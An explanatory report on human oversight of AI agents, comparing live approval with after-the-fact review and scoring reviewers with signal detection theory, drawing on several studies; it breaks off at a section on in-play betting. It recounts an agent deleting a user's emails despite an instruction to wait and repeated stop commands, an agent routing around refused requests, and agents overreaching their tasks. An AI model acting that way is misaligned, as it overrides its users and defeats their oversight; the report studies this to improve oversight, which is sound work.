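# Human Review of AI Agent Actions: Live Approval Compared with Review After the Fact

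## When people can review an agent's actions, and how to score their judgment

Human review of AI agents means having people check what an AI system does when it acts on someone's behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using software tools as well as producing text. It can send emails, run commands on a computer, change files and pay invoices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents ranging from those that need a person to confirm every action to those that carry out many steps without confirmation.

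People check agents in two main ways. In live approval, the agent waits while a person allows or blocks a proposed action. In after-the-fact review, a person examines actions that have already taken effect, using logs, results or a summary. Someone who approves live can stop a mistake before it does damage, but usually decides quickly and without knowing how the action will turn out. A later reviewer can see the results and may have more time to study them, but any damage they find may be irreversible. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that proposals for such oversight typically don't specify what it should consist of.

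### From standing rules to the morning after

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox of several thousand messages by archiving newsletters, deleting junk and answering a few invitations. The owner can first control the agent by setting rules before it starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simple version, in which people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for whole categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. A "never" rule for deletion needs no further attention from the owner. But the owner has to write it without knowing which cases will come up, and it will block the deletion of real junk too.

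Next the owner can ask for a plan. The agent proposes to archive everything from forty senders and delete promotions older than a year, and the owner strikes out two of the senders. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, many of whom worked this way. They drafted plans with the agent and cut large jobs into small pieces, partly to have less to check and repair afterwards. Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

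Once work begins, the owner can require live approval. Before each deletion, the owner receives a permission prompt, a message for allowing or denying that action, and nothing happens until the owner answers. The owner can instead choose live monitoring, which means watching the agent's commands as they run and being able to interrupt, without having to approve each one. The developers in the interviews rarely did this. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and some said that correcting an agent mid-task was unreliable, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

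A staged action is one the agent prepares in a draft, copy or queue so that a person can review it before it has any outside effect. In the inbox, the agent would move messages to a folder named "to delete" and save its replies as drafts. The owner would look through both after dinner and approve the deletions and replies that are fine.

The remaining chance to review an agent's actions comes after it has taken them. The owner reads the trace (the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, tool results and commentary) or searches the trash for anything that should not be there. The developers talked about this kind of oversight most. In a longer-term form, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, someone looks at results over days or weeks and changes the system so that it does not repeat its mistakes. This cannot save an email the agent has already lost, but it may prevent later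 losses.

### The agent that deleted a safety researcher's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave almost exactly this task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She described what happened in posts on X, and the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced the main post and described its screenshots. Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 in the evening and told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. It kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's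 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were gone by the time she killed the processes there.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a session that has grown too long for the model to hold. She said this removed the instruction to wait. The same workflow had run without trouble for weeks on a small test inbox. Her diagnosis is not certain, because Windows Central also quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and had not worked out whether she missed one.

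Yue's request for what sounds like live approval was only an instruction to the agent, and no separate software blocked the deletions until she answered. Yan draws the same lesson from the case: an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Once the instruction was gone, Yue was doing live monitoring with a stop command that did not work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such controls "pseudo-options" and give a malfunctioning stop button as an example.

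### Time, information and power to prevent

Yue's case suggests that live oversight is not necessarily the stronger kind. She was watching as it happened and understood what was going on within a minute or two, but this helped her very little. The words "live" and "after" each cover three things that don't always occur together.

One difference is how long the reviewer can think before having to decide. Live approval is often hurried, either because someone wants the agent to get on with its work or because there is an outside deadline. But if an agent is tidying an inbox, a permission prompt can sit unanswered all night, and the inbox simply stays untidy until morning. In live monitoring, by contrast, the agent does not wait for the person watching.

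A later reviewer can also have more information, including how the action turned out. Suppose an owner lets the agent delete a message from an unknown address in January, then learns in March that it held the only copy of a lease. More time to think in January would not have revealed this, although opening the message might have. A later reviewer can also see patterns across hundreds of actions that would not be visible in a single approval prompt.

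The two kinds of review also differ in how much power they give the reviewer to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues list such power among four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention) and the right intentions. Live approval gives the reviewer full power if the software actually holds the action back. With after-the-fact review, the reviewer's power depends on the recoverable share, the part of the harm that someone can still undo when the review finds it. Gmail keeps messages in its trash for 30 days. If Yue's emails went there, as the wording of the commands suggests, a reviewer could have restored nearly all of them that same evening but none in April.

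Staging can give a reviewer time and control without knowledge of the results. An owner who goes through the "to delete" folder after dinner has plenty of time and complete control over what gets deleted, but still does not know about the lease. If an experiment finds that people judge better after the fact, the reason might be the extra time or the knowledge of results. The distinction matters because a designer can give a live reviewer more time, but not knowledge of what happens later.

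### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Comparing reviewers' judgment requires a score, and the obvious scores are misleading. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using one from signal detection theory, a set of methods psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise.

Scoring a reviewer's judgment starts from three quantities. The hit rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks or flags. The base rate is the share of all reviewed actions that are harmful, which depends on the agent and its task, not on the reviewer.

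Now imagine that every action strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves set partly on top of each other. The distance between the peaks is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d'. Somewhere along the scale the reviewer draws a line and blocks everything beyond it. That line is the decision criterion, written c. Both follow from the two rates:

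d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2. The formulas assume the two curves have the same width. A higher d' means the reviewer is better at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones. A lower c means only that the reviewer blocks on weaker evidence.

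Take 1,000 agent actions, 5 of them harmful, and three invented reviewers who each see all of them.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked (of 5) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Acceptable actions blocked (of 995) | 20 | 4 | 71 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of all actions approved | 97.6% | 99.3% | 92.6% |

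Ana and Ben are equally good at telling the two kinds of action apart, but Ana is more cautious, so she makes one more catch and 16 more needless blocks than Ben. Chloe is as cautious as Ana but worse at telling the actions apart, so she makes fewer catches and more needless blocks. Ben and Chloe would look identical if judged by hit rate alone.

The order of the three reviewers by approval rate has little to do with their skill. Chloe, the weakest judge, approves the least. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of these actions, and a person who clicks "allow" without reading would approve 100%. Studies of permission prompts commonly report high approval rates, but a high rate does not by itself show bad judgment, because when harm is rare, good reviewers and people who never read the prompts both approve nearly everything. Plain accuracy is no better as a measure of skill, since the person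 who never reads a prompt makes the right call 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for Ben and 97.9% for Ana.

In Yan's experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of those 7 and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the other 11. Pooled across the group, that gives a d' of about 1.8 and an approval rate of about 73%. With the same two blocking rates, the approval rate would rise to 94% if only 5 in 1,000 actions were harmful, even though the reviewers' judgment had not changed.

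Leaning toward approval can even be the right policy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on work-sample tests, gives the standard rule for where to draw the line. Block an action when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from an acceptable one, where

β = (acceptable actions ÷ harmful actions) × (what is at stake in an acceptable action ÷ what is at stake in a harmful one)

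The stakes in each case are the value of a right decision plus the harm of a wrong one. With 5 harmful actions in 1,000, the first term is 199, so if the stakes were equal, a reviewer should block only on overwhelming evidence. If the stakes are 199 times as high for a harmful action as for an acceptable one, β falls to 1. Ana's setting is better if letting one harmful action through does more harm than 16 needless blocks, and Ben's is better if it does less. Most owners would want Ana to review permanent email deletions, but Ben will do for archiving newsletters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result, that a bias toward accepting an AI system's advice improves the outcome when the system is more accurate than the person.

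The two measures can also move separately, so tracking only the hit rate can miss a change in wrongful rejections. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, in place of people, check recommendations that sometimes contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of the care taken in preparing it, and the researchers varied how elaborate that account was. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed.

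Scoring people's judgment depends on an answer key for which actions are overreach. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it. By that standard, 30 of the 34 people failed when they let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though some of them may just have thought phoning was a good idea.

Scores are also unreliable when harmful actions are rare. With only 5 harmful actions, one lucky catch raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points, and a reviewer who catches all 5 gets an infinite d'. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of harmful actions, which turns 5 out of 5 into 92%. False alarms can also be too rare to help explain a falling hit rate. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that a falling hit rate may mean weaker sensitivity, in which case false alarms should rise, or a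 greater reluctance to respond, in which case they should fall. If there were almost no false alarms to begin with, they cannot fall much further, and researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart.

Experimenters make up for the shortage of bad actions by planting many more than a working agent would produce, as Yan did with 7 in 18, but this changes how reviewers respond. In two experiments on barely perceptible touch, *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports that people who expected a stimulus to be likely needed less evidence to say they had felt one, and their hit rate was higher. Reviewers who see a bad action every few minutes are probably quicker to block than they would be after a month of harmless prompts, so hit rates from such experiments are likely to overstate how well reviewers catch bad actions in real use.

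## How well people judge agent actions when asked to approve them live

In experiments on live approval with ordinary permission prompts, people caught 14% of the bad actions in one study, 45% in another and 60% in a third. The lowest figure comes from by far the largest study. That study also had the smallest proportion of bad actions, which are rare in normal use.

### One dangerous command per session

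Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team customers. In this mode a classifier, a separate AI model that checks actions for danger, does most of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

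Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

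The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

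The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have given a hit rate of 89.6%, barely above the classifier's own. The testers also did worse on the commands the classifier allowed, where a second check was most needed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so this compares different people, not the same people as they tired. Some of the drop could be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers to begin with. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it as they gained experience, with their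 approval rate rising from 27.9% to 42.4%.

The artificial setting could have biased the 13.6% figure in either direction. Testers had none of their own code at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do serious harm on a study's computer. But they may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was assessing them.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that the product was becoming the default. It both decided which commands were clearly dangerous and wrote the classifier's blocking rules, so its labels and rules probably reflect the same idea of danger. That would make the classifier look better than it is, but it doesn't explain why testers approved 910 of the commands.

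A larger gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate on these prompts for either the testers or the classifier. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best evidence that this one doesn't block everything comes from an earlier version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Some of those cases were in the test set because an employee had refused them.

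In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. So the 89% applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. When the difficulty lies in what the user meant, a person who reads the prompt has an obvious advantage. Anthropic wrote that the earlier version was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

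### What Claude Code users approve

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But as Ana's and Ben's scores showed, a careful reviewer of mostly harmless actions would approve about as many. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people read plans, but it is weaker evidence about how well they judge danger, because users can reject a safe plan just to have the work done another way.

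Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people have left on. In 80 of the 290 reports of agents damaging files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had set actions to be approved automatically.

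Anthropic also compared harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

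This comparison doesn't show which mode prevents more harm. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions in both, the rates would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

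### Three ways to supervise the same day

An experiment that assigns people to a method of supervision avoids some of these problems. In Yan's study, 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through the same scripted day. One of the three groups, with 34 people, was asked to approve every action. The assistant tidied an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a ride to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening. The seven cases of overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

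A second group had automated triage. A model had already screened each action, let eight harmless ones run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

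| | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated triage | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setup |

In the triage group, the model removed nearly half the prompts, and 70% of those remaining were overreach. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group that saw everything. They blocked slightly less overreach, but the gap of six percentage points could easily be chance in groups this small. Removing harmless prompts did not noticeably improve people's judgment of the rest over a day of 18 actions, though it might help more when someone faces hundreds of prompts.

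The standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided making firm ones. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information. That rule would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with the task, which required no private information, though people couldn't have known this in advance. The "ask" rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to the users, who approved 133 of them (67%). People who were asked to approve every action let through only 40% of overreach.

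Part of that gap arises because the most wary people chose "never", so they didn't receive the prompts that they would probably have refused. But the difference remains when everyone is counted. The assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people with standing rules, and of 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action. People also went back on answers they had given minutes earlier, in a questionnaire before the task. They received 56 prompts for actions they had said an assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them.

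Yan cannot say why the rule-setters were more lenient, because the experiment compared three whole designs that differed in how many prompts people saw and in what they did beforehand. Choosing "ask" may have felt like a precaution, so that by the time the prompt arrived they thought they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that people are poor judges of how well a permission system protects them.

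Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because it was short of participants. The later recruits might have differed from the rest, so Yan repeated the analysis without them. In the full sample, people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). In the randomised sample, the gap was 25 points (10 to 40). The result does not depend on the extra recruits, although the smaller analysis had only 16 people with standing rules. The difference between standing rules and triage is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

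### Why one study finds 14% and another 60%

In Yan's study, the people asked to approve every action had a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8. That figure was calculated as if the group were a single reviewer, which tends to understate the typical person's sensitivity when people differ in how cautious they are. Leaving out the phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved, raises the hit rate to 68% and d' to 2.0.

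The results of another experiment with matched hit and false-alarm rates fall between the two extremes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Others saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's actions so far.

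| | Bad actions shown | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported | unknown | unknown |

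The last row doesn't establish that Anthropic's testers were much worse at recognising danger, because their false-alarm rate is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their d' was about 0.8. If they refused only one harmless prompt in 500, it was 1.8, the same as in Yan's study. In that case they could tell dangerous actions from harmless ones just as well, but needed far stronger evidence before refusing.

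One likely reason for such reluctance is that Yan's participants expected problems. They met something questionable every two or three actions, while Anthropic's testers met it once. The questionnaire before the task had also asked Yan's participants about eight situations, and in five of them the assistant did something unrequested, such as posting a public update or permanently deleting an old record. Much the same actions appeared as overreach in the task a few minutes later.

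Participants in the two studies also had different demands on their attention. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, in a session that took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done, and the prompts interrupted them. This is closer to how people encounter permission prompts in practice, and it gives them a reason to click "allow" that is unrelated to whether the command looks safe.

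Yan also described each action in plain words, such as "Post publicly that you're going traveling". The consequences of a shell command are less obvious, and sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the raw invoices into that file. Nobody could spot this from the approval prompt alone.

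The full log raised the hit rate in that experiment from 45% to 67.5%, but only part of the gain came from better judgment, because the volunteers also refused more legitimate requests. If their false-alarm rate had stayed at 8.3%, the improvement in d' would have raised the hit rate only to about 59%. With the log, the median decision also took 39 seconds instead of 16, which is a lot to ask of someone who faces dozens of prompts a day.

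The 13.6% and 59.6% figures can both be right. Yan's figure comes from people who were concentrating, half expected trouble and could read what each action would do, while Anthropic's comes from people who were doing something else when a single bad command appeared among many good ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a developer using an agent at work, although a developer whose own files are at stake might well do better.

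### How developers decide what to read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

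Most respondents described a sensible way to divide their attention. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. Several interviewees also relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage. Nearly all respondents were relatively willing to let an agent read without changing anything, while 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files.

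People who ration their attention have to recognise a risky request before they have read it properly. Some look only at the file name or the title of the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. People who are wary of deletions may end up approving one this way.

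Deadlines make people even less likely to read the prompts. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result afterwards. Another objected that reading prompts defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These answers are self-reported, by volunteers recruited partly through online forums and professional contacts. They are also slightly inconsistent, with 70.1% saying they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half saying they read the requests carefully. Observing the same people at work would probably give lower numbers. The answers are more useful for showing what makes developers check a request closely than for estimating how often they do.

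Even after a correct refusal, the agent may still do what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

### Watching an agent and stepping in

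Live monitoring is harder than live approval because nothing on the screen shows when a decision is due. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it with 16 "dark patterns", manipulative designs that push people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks on websites containing these designs and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight more by watching recordings of it. They could pause a recording at any time. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

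Across the 16 tricks, people avoided the trick an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues count 14 of the 16 tasks as improved, but in four of those everyone avoided the trick in both conditions. About 11 people attempted each task in each condition, so the results for individual tricks are rough.

Most of the good outcomes may be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. When the researchers ran Operator unsupervised on the same tasks, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the human experiment, supervised tasks ended well at least 91% of the time with those 11 tricks, but only 54% of the time on average with the other five. If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people made the right decision only about half the time when it was left to them. That was still better than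 the 33% they managed on those five without an agent, perhaps because the pause for confirmation prompted them to look at something they would normally click past.

The experiment gives no false-alarm rate, and its scoring rewarded caution. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and this counted as avoiding the trick even if they hadn't noticed it. Someone who skipped every task would have had a perfect score. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas someone who stops a real agent has to finish the job or start again.

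People also noticed less when supervising. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one said of the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and the web page, often missing actions as the screen changed. They could pause the recordings, but people can't always pause a working agent, as Yue found with her inbox.

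People also had trouble intervening when they oversaw a working agent on live websites. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of oversight with 48 people. The forms differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The form of oversight affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Overseeing the agent through a plan reduced the number of problematic actions, but did not make people correspondingly better at intervening when one appeared. Having a way to stop the agent was not enough, because intervention also depended partly on whether people recognised that the moment called for their judgment.

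## What time pressure does to judgment, with evidence from in-play betting

Every reviewer faces a trade-off, because reading for longer catches more mistakes but delays the work. The developer who had three hours to deliver something, and planned to read no prompts, took an extreme position on it. Experiments and betting markets suggest that hurrying does less harm than one might expect when a judgment is simple, but that it does much more harm when people already lean towards one answer or have to work out a second implication.

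### How settling for less evidence saves time

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a reviewer has to block or allow an action and starts undecided, at zero. As the reviewer reads, evidence moves a running total up towards "block" or down towards "allow". The reviewer blocks if the total reaches a and allows if it reaches −a. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, but random noise of size s also pushes it about, so it sometimes reaches the wrong bound first. The chance of a correct decision and the average time it takes are

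P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where exp is the exponential function and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

A hurried reviewer lowers a, which means settling for less evidence. If v and s are both 1, halving a from 1 to 0.5 cuts accuracy from 88% to 73% and mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23, in arbitrary units. Waiting for more evidence has diminishing returns. Doubling a from 1 to 2 adds only 10 points of accuracy and makes the decision take two and a half times as long. A reviewer with hundreds of prompts to answer therefore has good reason not to be that careful with all of them.

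The rate v depends on how clearly the prompt shows what the action will do. If v doubles, the hurried reviewer with a bound of 0.5 gets back to 88% accuracy in a quarter of the time the more careful reviewer needed. If v is zero, accuracy stays at 50% however long the reviewer thinks. The request to send report.csv to the auditor was such a case, because the prompt did not show that the file held raw invoices.

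Reviewers usually expect most actions to be harmless, so few start undecided. In the model, a reviewer with this expectation starts closer to "allow". A starting point of −0.3 would suit someone who thinks harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by only 1.8 to 1 and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Even this slight lean toward allowing makes hurrying much more dangerous.

| Bound (a) | Mean time, starting undecided | Accuracy, starting undecided | Hit rate, starting at −0.3 | False-alarm rate, starting at −0.3 |
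|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 77% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% | 38% | 8% |

Halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 now halves the hit rate, because the reviewer starts most of the way to "allow". Sensitivity (d') falls from 2.3 to 1.1 and the criterion (c) rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so the hurried reviewer is worse at telling harmful actions from safe ones and more reluctant to block. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who were trying to get coding work done, refused so few dangerous commands. If a reviewer believes that only 5 in 1,000 actions are harmful, the starting point is about −2.6, which is already past a bound of 1. The reviewer then approves without reading anything, unless the harm from a bad action is serious enough to move the starting point back inside the bound.

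The model predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Researchers mostly fit it to choices that take a second or two, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, but someone who checks a script reads it in steps and can look for more information.

### Taking an AI system's advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave online participants logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants under time pressure saw a countdown that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it ran out, but they could keep working.

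In the larger experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either under time pressure throughout or without it. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Each cell below gives the result without a countdown, then with one.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreement with wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.66, then 0.51 | 86, then 44 | |
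| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77, then 0.74 | 76, then 41 | 41%, then 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79, then 0.76 | 79, then 55 | 36%, then 44% |

People with AI advice kept their scores up under time pressure partly by copying it. When the advice shown with the puzzle was wrong or second-best, they gave the same answer as the AI system 59% of the time, up from 41% without time pressure. Their average score barely changed because the advice was usually good. With an agent whose actions are nearly all acceptable, this copying would be even harder to detect from the average score.

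Answering before seeing the advice gave people some protection against bad advice. Under time pressure, those who answered first agreed with bad advice 44% of the time, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. A permission prompt reverses this order by showing the reviewer the agent's proposal first.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues found that the countdown did much less harm. They had 159 people work in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the countdown. For people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the average score was 0.74 without the countdown and 0.72 with it. Agreement with bad advice rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. The differences were probably small because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared, so many of the blocks without a countdown were rushed too. Reviewers may also keep up the pace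 of a busy day when they no longer need to.

Time limits had a mixed effect on experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. Each time, half the images had a time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect estimate after seeing an incorrect one from the AI system. That share did not rise under time limits, but these errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI system in general.

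Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 40 cases, so Rosbach and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate increase. Some of those cases may also have been unrelated to the AI system, because people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again.

Earlier research on time pressure and reliance is inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. Part of the explanation may be that hurried people stay with the answer they have first, whether it is their own or the machine's. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer and then saw the AI system's. Cutting the time they had to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI system less. The rise from 36% to 44% in the table doesn't fit this explanation very well,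 but it was small. If the explanation is right, hurrying a reviewer who is looking at an agent's proposal will generally make them more likely to approve it.

### One tennis match, two prices

People lose little if they give a fictional alien the wrong medicine, but bettors risk their own money. The same betting market also operates both with and without time pressure. Bettors can spend hours on a price before a match, but during play they have to revise it after every point.

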